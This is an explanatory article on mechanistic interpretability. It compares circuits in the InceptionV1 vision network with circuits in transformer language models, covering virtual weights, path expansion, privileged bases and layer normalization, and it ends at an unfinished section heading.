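# What a circuit is in a transformer language model, compared with one in a vision network

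## What a circuit is in a vision network, and what a transformer is made of

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain, step by step, how a trained neural network computes its outputs. The network contains weights, which are numbers that stay fixed once training ends, and activations, which are numbers that change with every input. A circuit is a part of the network small enough for a researcher to describe. It consists of a few of the things the network represents and the weights that connect them. The idea took its present form in work on networks that classify images. Researchers have since applied it to language models, whose architecture is quite different, and have had to change much of the definition.

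The work on images centred on InceptionV1, a convolutional network that Google researchers published in 2014 and trained to sort photographs into the ImageNet categories, about a hundred of which are dog breeds. Each of its layers consists of channels, which researchers call neurons. A neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so its output is a map of where some pattern occurs. To get a neuron's value at one position, the network takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values in a small window around that position and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. This last step, called the ReLU, is the only part of the calculation that is not multiplication or addition. InceptionV1 has roughly ten thousand neurons, few enough for a group of people to study one at a time.

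### The 2020 definitions

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) made three claims about such networks. They called the claims speculative and modeled them on three claims about cells that the physiologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third was badly wrong.

The first claim in *Zoom In* is that features are the fundamental unit of a neural network and that they correspond to directions. In a layer with *n* neurons, the activations on a given input form a list of *n* numbers, which is a point in an *n*-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and the value of that combination is the value of the feature. The simplest case is a single neuron, with a weight of one on itself and zero on all the others, and most of the paper's examples are of this kind. *Zoom In* calls a feature meaningful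 if it genuinely responds to a property of the input that a person could put into words, such as a curve or a floppy ear.

The second claim concerns circuits, which are subgraphs of the network. A circuit's nodes are features, and its edges are the network's weights between them. Two features have an edge between them if and only if they lie in adjacent layers. If *W* is the matrix of weights between the two layers, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the row vectors that pick out the two features, the weight of the edge is *n*₁*Wn*₂ᵀ. When both features are single neurons, this is just one entry of *W*. In a convolutional layer, the edge has a small grid of weights, one for each relative position of the two neurons. Because the edges come from the network's own weights, a researcher can read them off instead of estimating them. Many of the circuits that Olah and colleagues studied had fewer than a dozen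 features, though the definition sets no limit on size.

The third claim, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different models and on different tasks. The evidence for it was thin in 2020, as the authors acknowledged. They had found curve detectors and one other family of low-level features in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network), and also in networks trained on images of places instead of objects, but they had made no systematic comparison. If universality turned out to be false, circuit research could continue, but it would have to focus on a few important models, because findings about one would not carry over to others.

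### One circuit worked through

The best-studied example is a family of ten curve-detecting neurons in a layer called mixed3b (3b for short), described in *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020). Each neuron responds to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of around 60 pixels. Each prefers a different orientation, and together they cover nearly the full circle. Colour, brightness and texture have little effect on their responses. They are inactive most of the time. The one studied most closely, 3b:379, fires in 11% of cases.

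The previous layer, 3a, already has simpler curve detectors, which are a main source of input to the detectors in 3b. A 5×5 convolution connects the two layers, so a grid of 25 weights joins each early detector to each later one. A positive weight means that the early neuron raises the later neuron's value when it fires at that position, and a negative weight means that it lowers it. When Olah and colleagues plotted the grid for two detectors that prefer the same orientation, the large positive weights lay in an arc shaped like the curve that the later neuron detects, with small negative or zero weights around them. The later neuron therefore gets its highest value when short pieces of curve, each tangent to the arc, sit at every point along it.

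When the early detector has the opposite orientation, the weights form the same arc but are negative, so they inhibit the later neuron. Early detectors in the two preceding layers also respond faintly to a curve turned by 180 degrees. This fault is gone by layer 3b, and inhibition of this kind would remove it. If the two orientations are close but not identical, the positive weights are often stronger on the side of the arc where the early detector fits better. Across the family of later detectors, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the preferred orientation. Together, these weights amount to an algorithm for detecting curves that the network learned in training.

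It leaves out many smaller weights from other neurons that also feed the curve detectors, often with unknown roles. The 25 weights are also a slight simplification. InceptionV1 first reduces the channels of 3a to a smaller number, then applies the five-by-five window. The published grid is the product of these two steps and ignores a ReLU between them.

With that reservation, a later neuron's value before its own ReLU is a linear function of the activations in the layer below. On any particular image, a researcher can therefore multiply each of those activations by its weight to get each earlier neuron's exact contribution to the sum. Cammarata and colleagues did this for images on which 3b:379 had fired although a human labeller had seen no curve. Many of these images turned out to contain a faint curve.

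Circuits can also span several layers, with edges linking each layer to the next. Olah and colleagues traced a circuit that recognises dog heads across four layers. It has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step, and at the end another set of neurons takes input from both and responds to a head facing either way. The researchers were somewhat surprised that training had produced such an orderly circuit, since it would have been easier to detect a jumble of fur, eyes and snout in any arrangement.

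### Why the weights become readable

A weight of 0.2 between channel 40 of one layer and channel 379 of the next can't be interpreted without knowing what the two channels represent. In *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah compared this to reading a program whose variables have all lost their definitions. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss et al., 2021) similarly compares the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program. In both cases, the remedy is to work out the variables first. Once a researcher knows that the first channel detects a small curve at some angle and the second detects a larger curve at the same angle, the weight can be read as a claim that a small curve at this spot counts as evidence for the larger one. The claim can be tested, because anyone who understands the circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing the weights.

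Everything therefore rests on having identified the two ends correctly. For the curve detectors, Olah and colleagues offered seven kinds of evidence:

1. Feature visualization: a computer adjusts an image until the neuron fires as strongly as possible, and the result is reliably an image of a curve.
2. Dataset examples: the ImageNet pictures that excite the neuron most contain curves in the expected orientation.
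3. Synthetic examples: drawn curves of varying angle, radius and background excite it as predicted.
4. Joint tuning: as one rotates a picture, one detector gradually falls silent and its neighbour in the family starts to fire.
5. Implementation: the weights into the neuron form a recognisable method of detecting curves.
6. Use: later neurons that take input from it detect things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
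7. A handwritten circuit: weights set by hand, on the basis of this understanding alone, behave much like the original.

Only the last three depend on the circuit, so the first four give some protection against circular reasoning. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) carried out the seventh in full, and their artificial neurons approximated the natural ones over a range of radii and orientations.

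The case that 3b:379 is a curve detector is weakest at low activations. Its strong activations nearly always come from curves, but they are rare. For *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how the neuron had responded to them. When each activation level is weighted by its size and frequency, clear and imperfect curves together account for 55% of the total. Cammarata and colleagues attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. That is plausible, since Cammarata had missed some faint curves, but the neuron could still have a rare second function.

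### Neurons with several meanings

Other neurons have more than one meaning. InceptionV1 contains a neuron, 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. No common property explains this, and feature visualization produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car bonnets separately. Olah and colleagues called such neurons polysemantic and regarded them as a major obstacle to their programme because they make the connections between neurons hard to interpret. Suppose a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings. A single weight then has to serve for all 25 possible connections between their meanings. Perhaps only one of these matters to the network and the rest are side effects, but we can't tell which from the weight alone, even with a full description of both neurons.

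The proposed explanation for such neurons is superposition. A layer can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over many neurons in overlapping patterns. This is possible because a space of *n* dimensions has room for exponentially many directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, though only *n* that are exactly so. The features interfere with one another, but only slightly if they seldom occur together.

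In their example, a neuron in the layer mixed4c detects cars, with positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its input window and from car-window detectors at the top. They found no pure car neuron in the next layer, where the car feature appeared to be spread over several neurons that mainly detected dogs. Since a photograph rarely shows a car and a dog's head in the same place, a later layer could in principle still tell the two apart, and the network would have saved a neuron. However, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argues that he and Olah misread the circuit, because no later neuron recovers the car from that combination.

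Superposition matters for the definition of a circuit whether or not this example is correct. If superposition occurs, the proper nodes are directions that span many neurons, and researchers have to find those directions before they can read the edges between them. The 2020 definition allowed for this by defining nodes in terms of directions, but it included no method for finding them.

### The parts of a transformer

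Almost all current language models are transformers, and most are decoder-only models, which take a stretch of text and predict what comes next. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this architecture in a form meant for analyzing its parts. Its equations give the same results as the usual ones but are far slower to compute.

The text first has to become numbers. A program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000 in their models. The name "Ralph" may be one token when a space precedes it, but split into "R" and "alph" at the start of a paragraph, where there is no space. The model then looks up each token in a table called the embedding, which holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. These vectors have hundreds of dimensions in small models and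 may have tens of thousands in large ones.

The model keeps one running vector, called the residual stream, for each position in the text. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer computes something from it and adds the result back in, so at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all the layers so far. The stream itself does no processing. Layers pass information to each other only through it, and a late layer can use what an early layer added even if dozens of others lie between them.

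The layers come in pairs, each with an attention layer followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer. Elhage and colleagues call each pair a residual block. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 96 of these blocks.

An attention layer moves information between positions, and it is the only part of the model that does. It consists of several attention heads, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream separately. Write *x*ᵢ for the residual stream at position *i*. A head first decides how much each position should receive from each earlier one:

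- It multiplies *x*ᵢ by a matrix *W*_Q to get a query for position *i*, and multiplies each *x*ⱼ by a matrix *W*_K to get a key for position *j*.
- The dot product of query and key is a score for that pair of positions. A function called softmax turns the scores for position *i* into positive shares *A*ᵢⱼ that add up to one. In a decoder-only model, *j* may be *i* itself or any earlier position, but never a later one.

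These shares form the head's attention pattern. The head also multiplies each *x*ⱼ by a third matrix, *W*_V, to get a value, a short vector of perhaps 64 or 128 numbers. It averages the values, weighted by the shares, then multiplies the average by an output matrix, *W*_O, and adds the result to the residual stream at position *i*. The head's output at position *i* is therefore *W*_O Σⱼ *A*ᵢⱼ *W*_V *x*ⱼ. The queries and keys determine which positions the head takes information from, while *W*_V and *W*_O determine what it takes and what it adds at position *i*.

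Elhage and colleagues trained very small transformers and found attention heads that partly specialise in names split into more than one token. When the current token is "R" and " Ralph" has appeared earlier as a single token, the head attends strongly to that earlier position and makes "alph" more likely as the next token.

The MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix of input weights, which typically gives four times as many numbers as the stream has dimensions, and passes each number through a smooth function similar to the ReLU. The results are the activations of the layer's neurons. The layer then multiplies these activations by a matrix of output weights, which gives a vector the size of the residual stream, and adds that vector to the stream. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes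 each neuron as adding one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to the residual stream. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters.

The model also rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer takes its input. Accounts of circuits often leave out this step, which is called layer normalization. Researchers can fold most of it into the neighbouring weights, but a scaling factor that differs from position to position remains.

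After the last block, the unembedding matrix turns the final vector at each position into one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. A transformer with no blocks would have only the embedding and the unembedding, and could learn only which token tends to follow which, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". Everything else a transformer does comes from what the attention heads and MLP layers add.

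### Where the old definition stops working

In InceptionV1, the neuron was the obvious first candidate for a circuit's node, and the weights from one layer to the next were the edges. A transformer has several candidates for a node. An MLP neuron has a single activation, like a channel in a vision network, but may be polysemantic. An attention head outputs a vector and also has an attention pattern. The residual stream is the sum of what other components have written to it, and a feature could be any direction in it.

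The edges are also hard to define. No weight matrix directly connects the neurons of one MLP layer to those of the next. A neuron's output is added to the residual stream, along with the output of every earlier layer, and an attention head may carry it to a different position before it reaches a later neuron. How much a head carries depends on its attention pattern, which changes with the text, whereas the grid of weights between two curve detectors is the same for every image. Elhage and colleagues concluded that the circuits approach had to be "significantly rethought" for language models. Defining a circuit in a transformer therefore requires deciding which of these parts count as nodes and what number belongs on the edge between two of them.

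## Matching the parts: from convolution weights to weights through the residual stream

Each part of a convolutional network has a rough counterpart in a transformer, but none of the matches is exact.

| In a vision network | In a transformer | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | MLP neuron | A channel takes input from a window of positions, an MLP neuron only from its own position |
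| Position in the image | Position in the text | Text has one dimension, and in a decoder-only model later positions can't contribute to earlier ones |
| Offset within the kernel | Attention head | An offset is the same for every input, while many heads attend at different distances in different texts |
| Adjacent layer | Any earlier layer | The model stores no weights between two MLP layers, so a researcher has to calculate them |

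Of the matched parts, channels and MLP neurons are the most alike. Both have one activation at each position, use the same weights at every position, and pass their weighted sum through a function applied to each unit separately. But an MLP neuron takes input only from its own position, while a channel in InceptionV1 can also take input from neighbouring positions. If the neuron's activation depends on an earlier word, an attention head must have brought information about that word to the neuron's position, much as a convolution's window brings in information from neighbouring positions.

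Attention layers have far fewer position-specific weights than convolutions. *Translution* (2025), which proposes a layer combining convolution and self-attention, points out that a convolution kernel learns separate weights for each direction and distance. An attention layer instead applies the same query, key and value matrices at every position. In an image model, these matrices alone don't capture whether one patch is to the left or right of another, so the model needs an extra encoding of position.

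### Virtual weights

When a neuron in an early MLP layer has activation *a*, the layer adds *a* times *u* to the residual stream, where *u* is the neuron's column in the layer's output matrix. A neuron in a later MLP layer takes the dot product of its input weights, *w*, with the stream. Since the stream is a sum, the dot product has a separate term for everything that earlier layers added. The early neuron's term is *a*(*w*·*u*), so *w*·*u* plays the same role as the weight between two channels in InceptionV1. Elhage and colleagues call *w*·*u* a virtual weight.

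The virtual weights between two whole layers form the matrix *W*_I²*W*_O¹, the later layer's input matrix times the earlier layer's output matrix (the raised numbers label the layers). The calculation is the same however far apart the layers are. An MLP neuron in a transformer has a direct edge to every neuron in every later MLP layer, whereas the vision definition allowed edges only between features in adjacent layers. A model with 96 blocks, like GPT-3, has 4,560 pairs of MLP layers, each with its own matrix of virtual weights.

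Vision researchers had already used something similar, which *Visualizing Weights* calls "expanded weights". These connect neurons several layers apart and are computed by multiplying the weight matrices in between while ignoring the nonlinearities. They are useful for skipping a layer that squeezes many channels into a few, but they can mislead. For example, the InceptionV1 neuron 3b:345 detects boundaries between fine and coarse texture, whichever side the fine texture is on. A neuron two layers back excites some of the detectors that feed 3b:345 and inhibits others. These effects cancel in the expanded weights, so the earlier neuron looks irrelevant even though it matters for both arrangements of the textures.

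Virtual weights avoid the error of ignoring a ReLU, because the residual stream only adds between one layer's output and another layer's input. Elhage and colleagues note that this is unusual even among networks with a running sum, because the residual networks used for images apply a nonlinearity to the sum itself or whenever a layer takes input from it. The one complication on this path in a transformer is layer normalization.

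However, a virtual weight describes only the direct path. The early neuron may also affect the later neuron by changing the activations of a layer between them. That influence passes through the middle layer's nonlinearity, and a circuit has to include it as two edges with a node between them.

### Expanding the input to one neuron

Elhage and colleagues worked out the full input to an MLP neuron for a model with a single block, leaving aside biases and layer normalization. Write *t*ᵢ for the token at position *i*, as a list with a one in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros elsewhere. The embedding matrix *W*_E turns it into the vector *W*_E*t*ᵢ. Each attention head *h* then adds its output, which is a share *A*ʰᵢⱼ of what it takes from each position *j*. The matrices *W*_V and *W*_O always act one after the other, so we can combine them into *W*_OV = *W*_O*W*_V. When the MLP layer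 takes its input, the stream at position *i* is

*x*ᵢ = *W*_E*t*ᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ *A*ʰᵢⱼ *W*ʰ_OV *W*_E*t*ⱼ

and multiplying by the MLP's input matrix *W*_I gives the values of all its neurons before the nonlinearity:

*W*_I*x*ᵢ = *W*_I*W*_E*t*ᵢ + Σₕ Σⱼ *A*ʰᵢⱼ (*W*_I*W*ʰ_OV*W*_E)*t*ⱼ

This method is called path expansion because it turns a product of layers into a sum with one term for each path from the tokens to the neuron. The neuron's row in *W*_I*W*_E gives the amount each token in the vocabulary raises or lowers the neuron's input when it is the current token. The neuron's row in *W*_I*W*ʰ_OV*W*_E does the same for tokens that head *h* attends to. A token's actual contribution through the head is its number in that row times the share of attention it receives.

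Every number in these lists therefore has a definite meaning, unlike the neuron's raw input weights. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 12 heads, as in most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied, a single neuron has 13 lists, with 650,000 numbers in total.

The output side is simpler. If *W*_U is the unembedding matrix and *W*_O now stands for the MLP layer's output matrix, then *W*_U*W*_O shows how much each neuron raises or lowers each token's logit. This holds for the last MLP layer of a model of any depth.

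In a deeper model the same expansion works between one MLP layer and the next. If *b*ⱼ is the list of the first MLP layer's activations at position *j*, the second layer's input at position *i* includes *W*_I²*W*_O¹*b*ᵢ directly, and *A*ʰᵢⱼ(*W*_I²*W*ʰ_OV*W*_O¹)*b*ⱼ through each head *h* in the second block. But the expansion stops at the first layer's neurons and can't continue back to the tokens, because the layer's nonlinearity isn't a matrix we can multiply out. From there, Elhage and colleagues suggested working out what each neuron represents, what it responds to and what later parts use it for, as researchers had done for vision.

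### Convolution as a special case of attention

The expanded equation resembles a convolution. Take a convolution over text with one weight matrix, *W*ᵥ, for each offset *v*. Its output at position *i* is

*y*ᵢ = Σᵥ *W*ᵥ *x*ᵢ₋ᵥ

Now define an attention pattern *A*ᵛ that puts a share of one on the position *v* steps back and zero everywhere else, so that *A*ᵛᵢⱼ = 1 when *j* = *i* − *v*. Then

*y*ᵢ = Σᵥ Σⱼ *A*ᵛᵢⱼ *W*ᵥ *x*ⱼ

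which has the same form as the sum over heads. Any convolution is a sum of attention patterns with fixed offsets, each with its own weight matrix. The offset zero needs no head, since the stream itself already carries the current position's vector to the MLP layer. Attention is more general because its patterns don't have to be fixed.

Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2019), in *On the Relationship between Self-Attention and Convolutional Layers*, proved that a real attention layer can produce such patterns for images. Their construction uses one head for each of the *K*² offsets in a *K*×*K* kernel. They set the query and key matrices that act on the image content to zero, so that the score between two pixels depends only on the offset δ between them. They then choose a position encoding that makes this score −α‖δ − Δ‖² plus a constant, where Δ is the offset the head is meant to copy. The score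 is highest when δ = Δ. As α grows, softmax moves all the attention to that offset, and α = 46 is enough in 32-bit arithmetic.

The heads must also be wide enough. *W*_OV passes through a value vector that is much shorter than the residual stream, which limits the matrix's rank, the number of independent directions it can carry. A kernel has no such limit at any of its offsets, so the theorem guarantees only as many output channels as each head has dimensions. *Can Vision Transformers Perform Convolution?* (2021) extended the result to models that divide the image into square patches. Such a model needs only nine heads if the kernel is at most one pixel wider than two patches, and the paper proved that its head count for patches is the smallest possible.

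Cordonnier and colleagues also trained six-layer attention models with nine heads per layer to classify small images. In one model, the attention scores depended only on position, and the encoding gave each head a single centre of attention. During training, the heads' centres moved until they formed a grid around the current pixel, much like a 3×3 kernel. This model matched the accuracy of a small residual network, at 93.8%. When the scores could also depend on content, some heads in the second and third layers still attended at a fixed offset from the current pixel, while others attended according to the image's content.

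The proof also applies to text, where a kernel of width *K* needs *K* heads, but Cordonnier and colleagues had not tested text models and claimed only that such models can perform convolution. Elhage and colleagues found some of the necessary heads in their one-layer language models, which tended to have a few heads that strongly preferred certain relative positions, such as the current or previous token. They often saw heads that attend one token back but none that attend two back, which may be because a chain of two previous-token heads can already carry information from two tokens back.

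### A neuron that detects A followed by B

A very small model with two tokens, A and B, and a four-dimensional residual stream shows how the pieces fit together. The embedding of A is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the embedding of B is (0, 1, 0, 0). One attention head always attends to the previous token. Its *W*_OV copies the first coordinate into the third and the second into the fourth, so a previous A adds (0, 0, 1, 0) to the stream and a previous B adds (0, 0, 0, 1). The MLP layer has one ReLU neuron, with input weights (0, 1, 1, 0) and a bias of −1.

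The weights (0, 1, 1, 0) mean nothing until we know what the four coordinates hold. Multiplying them by *W*_E gives the neuron's virtual weights for the current token, which are 0 for A and 1 for B. Multiplying them by *W*_OV*W*_E gives the virtual weights for the previous token, which are 1 for A and 0 for B. Set side by side, these are the weights of a convolution kernel of width two:

| | One position back | Current position |
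|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 |

The kernel adds one for an A in the first place and one for a B in the second. Because of the bias, the neuron needs both before its output rises above zero. There are only four possible pairs to check:

| Previous token | Current token | Residual stream | Sum of virtual weights | After the bias | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 | 0 |
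| A | B | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | A | (1, 0, 0, 1) | 0 + 0 = 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | B | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron fires only on A followed by B. The first token of a text has nothing before it, so the head can only attend to that token. The residual stream is then the same as for AA or BB, so the neuron does not fire.

A head in a trained model is rarely this exact. If ours gave 90% of its attention to the previous token and 10% to the current one, the neuron's output on AB would fall from 1 to 0.9 and stay at zero on the other three pairs. If we read the virtual weights as a kernel, we would then slightly overestimate the response but still correctly identify what causes it.

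### When attention depends on content

If we replace the previous-token head with one that attends to the most recent A, wherever that is, and leave every other weight alone, the virtual weights don't change. An A that the head attends to still adds one, and so does a current B. But on the text ABB, the neuron now fires at both Bs, and on a longer text it would fire at a B that came hundreds of tokens after the A. It no longer detects a pair of adjacent tokens, and the table of weights can't be read as a kernel because its first column no longer corresponds to a fixed position in the text.

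The heads described earlier that complete split names are of this kind, since they attend to the full name at any distance. Such a head's virtual weights describe the effect of attending to a token, but a researcher also has to explain why the head attends to that token, which involves the query and key matrices and often other heads.

Softmax causes a further difference. A convolution sums over its window, so a kernel that responds to A at two offsets gives twice as much for two As as for one. The shares of an attention head always sum to one, so if a head divides its attention evenly between two As, the total is the same as for a single A. A head also has to attend to something when nothing in the text is relevant, and the model avoids unwanted effects by attending to a token whose value vector is small.

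Elhage and colleagues still thought the comparison with convolution was worth keeping. A head that attends to the previous verb has no fixed offset in tokens, but its offset is fixed if we count only verbs. They considered treating each attention pattern as a graph and each head as a convolution over that graph, but found it inelegant to need a different graph for every head. They also had a practical reason to keep the comparison. The 25 weights between two curve detectors form an arc when arranged in a grid, and that arc would be hard to notice in an unordered list. They hoped that sorting a neuron's weights by attention head would help in the same way.

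### Why coordinates of the stream make poor nodes

In the small example, each coordinate of the residual stream has a clear meaning only because we chose the embeddings that way. Suppose we replace the second and third coordinates with their sum and the third minus the second, each divided by √2. This rotates the stream by 45 degrees in that plane. The embedding of B becomes roughly (0, 0.71, −0.71, 0), and a previous A now adds (0, 0.71, 0.71, 0). The neuron's input weights become (0, 1.41, 0, 0). Multiplying these out gives the same virtual weights as before, so the neuron still fires on the same pair. But the second coordinate now mixes "the current token is B" with "the previous token was A", and the third does not affect the neuron.

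If we ignore a small complication from layer normalization, we can rotate the residual stream of any transformer without changing the function the model computes. We do this by multiplying every matrix that adds to the stream by a rotation, and every matrix that takes input from it by the reverse rotation. Nothing in the architecture, then, makes a feature more likely to lie along one coordinate than to spread over hundreds. Elhage and colleagues describe this as the residual stream having no privileged basis. Queries, keys and values don't have one either. Tokens and attention patterns do, and so do MLP activations, because the layer applies its nonlinearity to each neuron separately and rotating the activations first would change the result.

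Trained models do not follow the theory completely. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the coordinates had such outliers. Elhage and her colleagues also measured kurtosis, a statistic that rises when a few values are far larger than the rest. Kurtosis should be 3 if features point in random directions, but it was far higher in the model. It fell to almost exactly 3 when they applied a random rotation to the same activations.

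They tested the obvious explanations. Layer normalization treats coordinates individually, so they replaced it with a version that doesn't, and the outliers remained. Rounding errors could make some axes more convenient than others, but rotating the model's weights barely changed its loss. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. The stream's kurtosis in these models was almost exactly 3, and they performed as well as the original, so a transformer evidently doesn't need special coordinates to work.

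By elimination, they suspected Adam, the most common optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights during training) for transformers. Plain gradient descent moves all the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam instead rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of that weight's gradient, so the direction of its update depends on the choice of coordinates. Caples and Neuhaus, in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, tested this by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with each method. The kurtosis rose to more than 100 above its expected value with Adam but stayed at the expected value throughout training with gradient descent, which took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss.

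Singh (2026) explains the mathematics in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. Adam squares each coordinate of the gradient, and squaring then rotating gives a different result from rotating then squaring. Singh started pairs of transformers that computed the same function but whose queries and keys differed by a rotation within each head. Each pair stayed equivalent under gradient descent but diverged at the first step under Adam. By the end of training with Adam, their query-key products differed by 56%. These rotations act within a head, not on the residual stream, so the result supports the proposed mechanism but isn't direct evidence about the outliers. With Muon, a newer optimizer, rotating the gradient rotates the update in the same way, as it does with gradient descent. Whether a model has outlier coordinates may therefore depend largely on its optimizer.

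The outliers are real, but they are weak grounds for treating coordinates as the nodes of a circuit. They affect a small minority of coordinates, and a coordinate with unusually large values need not represent any one thing. The grounds are stronger if training encourages features to line up with the axes. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, forced most of a model's weights to be zero and found that individual coordinates of the stream often corresponded to natural concepts. This constraint favors the original axes because a rotation would turn many of the zeros into small non-zero weights.

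### The stream as a bottleneck

Even with the right directions in place of coordinates, the stream would be hard to study directly because it has to carry so much information between layers. A typical MLP layer has four neurons per dimension of the stream, so in a 50-layer model the first 25 layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, and so do the last 25. Elhage and colleagues call the stream a bottleneck and expect the earlier layers' outputs to share it in superposition, meaning that they overlap. This was a major reason they studied the virtual weights between parts instead of the stream itself.

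The crowding also affects the virtual weights. If the stream has *d* dimensions, the matrix *W*_I²*W*_O¹ between two MLP layers has 4*d* rows and 4*d* columns, but its rank can't exceed *d*, so training can't set each entry independently. When training gives two neurons a useful connection, it usually also creates small connections between other neurons, because their vectors aren't at right angles. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these interference weights and regard them as a central obstacle to describing how a model works in general, rather than how it handles one particular text. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes weights as the most natural basis for such a general account, since they hold in every context, but finds that superposition makes them hard to read directly. Whether a large virtual weight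 between two neurons is part of a circuit or just a side effect can't be identified from its value alone.

Whatever a layer adds to the residual stream stays there until another layer adds its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw signs that some MLP neurons do this. These neurons have output weights that point almost directly opposite to their input weights, so they partly remove what they detect in the stream. A strong edge from an early neuron to a late one can therefore have hardly any effect, if a neuron in between cancels most of the signal. Both the direct edge and the cancelling one are correct, but a researcher who looked at just one of them would misjudge the early neuron's importance.

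### What layer normalization leaves behind

All the calculations so far have ignored layer normalization. For a stream vector *x*, it computes

LN(*x*) = γ ⊙ (*x* − μ)/σ + β

where μ is the average of the vector's coordinates and σ is their standard deviation. The vectors γ and β stay fixed after training, and ⊙ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. Most of this is harmless. Subtracting the average is a linear operation that removes a single direction from the stream, and multiplying by γ is also linear, so a researcher can include both in the next layer's input matrix once and for all. The vector β becomes part of that layer's bias.

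Division by σ is the exception, because σ varies with the position and the text. The usual solution is to run the model, record σ and then treat it as a constant. Every contribution to a given neuron at a given position is divided by the same σ, so their relative sizes are still exact. Comparisons between neurons in different layers are less reliable, since each layer has its own σ.

A frozen σ can't show what would happen if one of the contributions were missing. The standard deviation depends on the whole stream, so removing one head's output also rescales everything else. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) calculated each GPT-2 Small attention head's effect on the correct token's logit with a frozen σ. They compared this with the change in the logit when they subtracted the head's output and recalculated σ. The frozen estimate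 was off by an average of 49% of the typical effect, a large error for a quantity that researchers often use to decide which heads belong in a circuit.

Baroni and colleagues also removed the problem by replacing the division by σ with division by a constant, one layer at a time, and training the model a little further after each change. This worked for all four sizes of GPT-2. On held-out text of the kind used for the extra training, the loss was 0.01 to 0.07 higher than in copies given the same extra training but with normalization kept. In GPT-2 Small without normalization, the calculated effects of heads on the logits were exactly right.

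The altered models, however, were overconfident in their predictions. GPT-2 Medium has three neurons in its last MLP layer with large output weights that raise or lower all the logits about equally. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so judging by their virtual weights, these neurons should do almost nothing. Yet holding any of them at its average value made the original model's predictions worse, while doing so in the model without normalization had no effect. The neurons control the original model's confidence by changing σ, so a circuit made only of virtual weights would omit what they do.

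### What had to be rethought

When Elhage and colleagues compared their work with the research on InceptionV1 in 2021, the first difference they named was attention heads, which they said were quite unlike anything in a convolutional network and needed a new approach. They saw the linear residual stream as both a difficulty and an opportunity. It has no privileged basis, so researchers can't examine it one unit at a time, but because it only adds, they can multiply out the paths that run through it.

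A less obvious change is that an edge into an attention score has two sources, which are multiplied together, whereas each edge between curve detectors has one source and one target, and their contributions add. Before softmax, the score that a head gives to a pair of positions is *x*ᵢᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K*x*ⱼ, which is linear in the stream at each position. If either side is zero, the score is zero whatever the other side contains, so neither source has an effect of its own.

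Elhage and colleagues could explain few of the neurons in MLP layers. The main exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model, which often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They had seen good theoretical reason for optimism, since MLP layers have a privileged basis, and they also have more dimensions than the residual stream, which should reduce the need for neurons with several meanings. They made much faster progress with attention heads, so most of their paper is about models without MLP layers.

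## Using attention heads and whole layers as nodes

The first working definition of a circuit in a language model used existing parts of the architecture as nodes: attention heads and whole MLP layers, with the embedding at one end and the logits at the other. An edge joins two nodes when the later one takes input from what the earlier one added to the residual stream. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) call such a subgraph a circuit if it is responsible for some behaviour. They acknowledge that their definition is coarser than the 2020 definition, whose nodes were features.

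Each node can take input from every earlier node, so the full graph is dense. GPT-2 Small, the usual test case, has 12 layers with 12 heads each and 12 MLP layers, which makes 158 nodes including the input and output. A head takes input in three places, through its query, key and value matrices. With a separate edge for each, the graph has 32,491 edges. Finding a circuit means deciding which few of them matter for the behaviour being studied.

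Researchers began with heads largely because MLP neurons had been hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues noticed that ordinary transformers contain some circuits made almost entirely of heads and embeddings. They studied such circuits in models with at most two attention layers and nothing else between the embedding and the logits. They expected this approach to explain only a small part of a large model, where many heads also interact with MLP layers.

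### The two halves of a head

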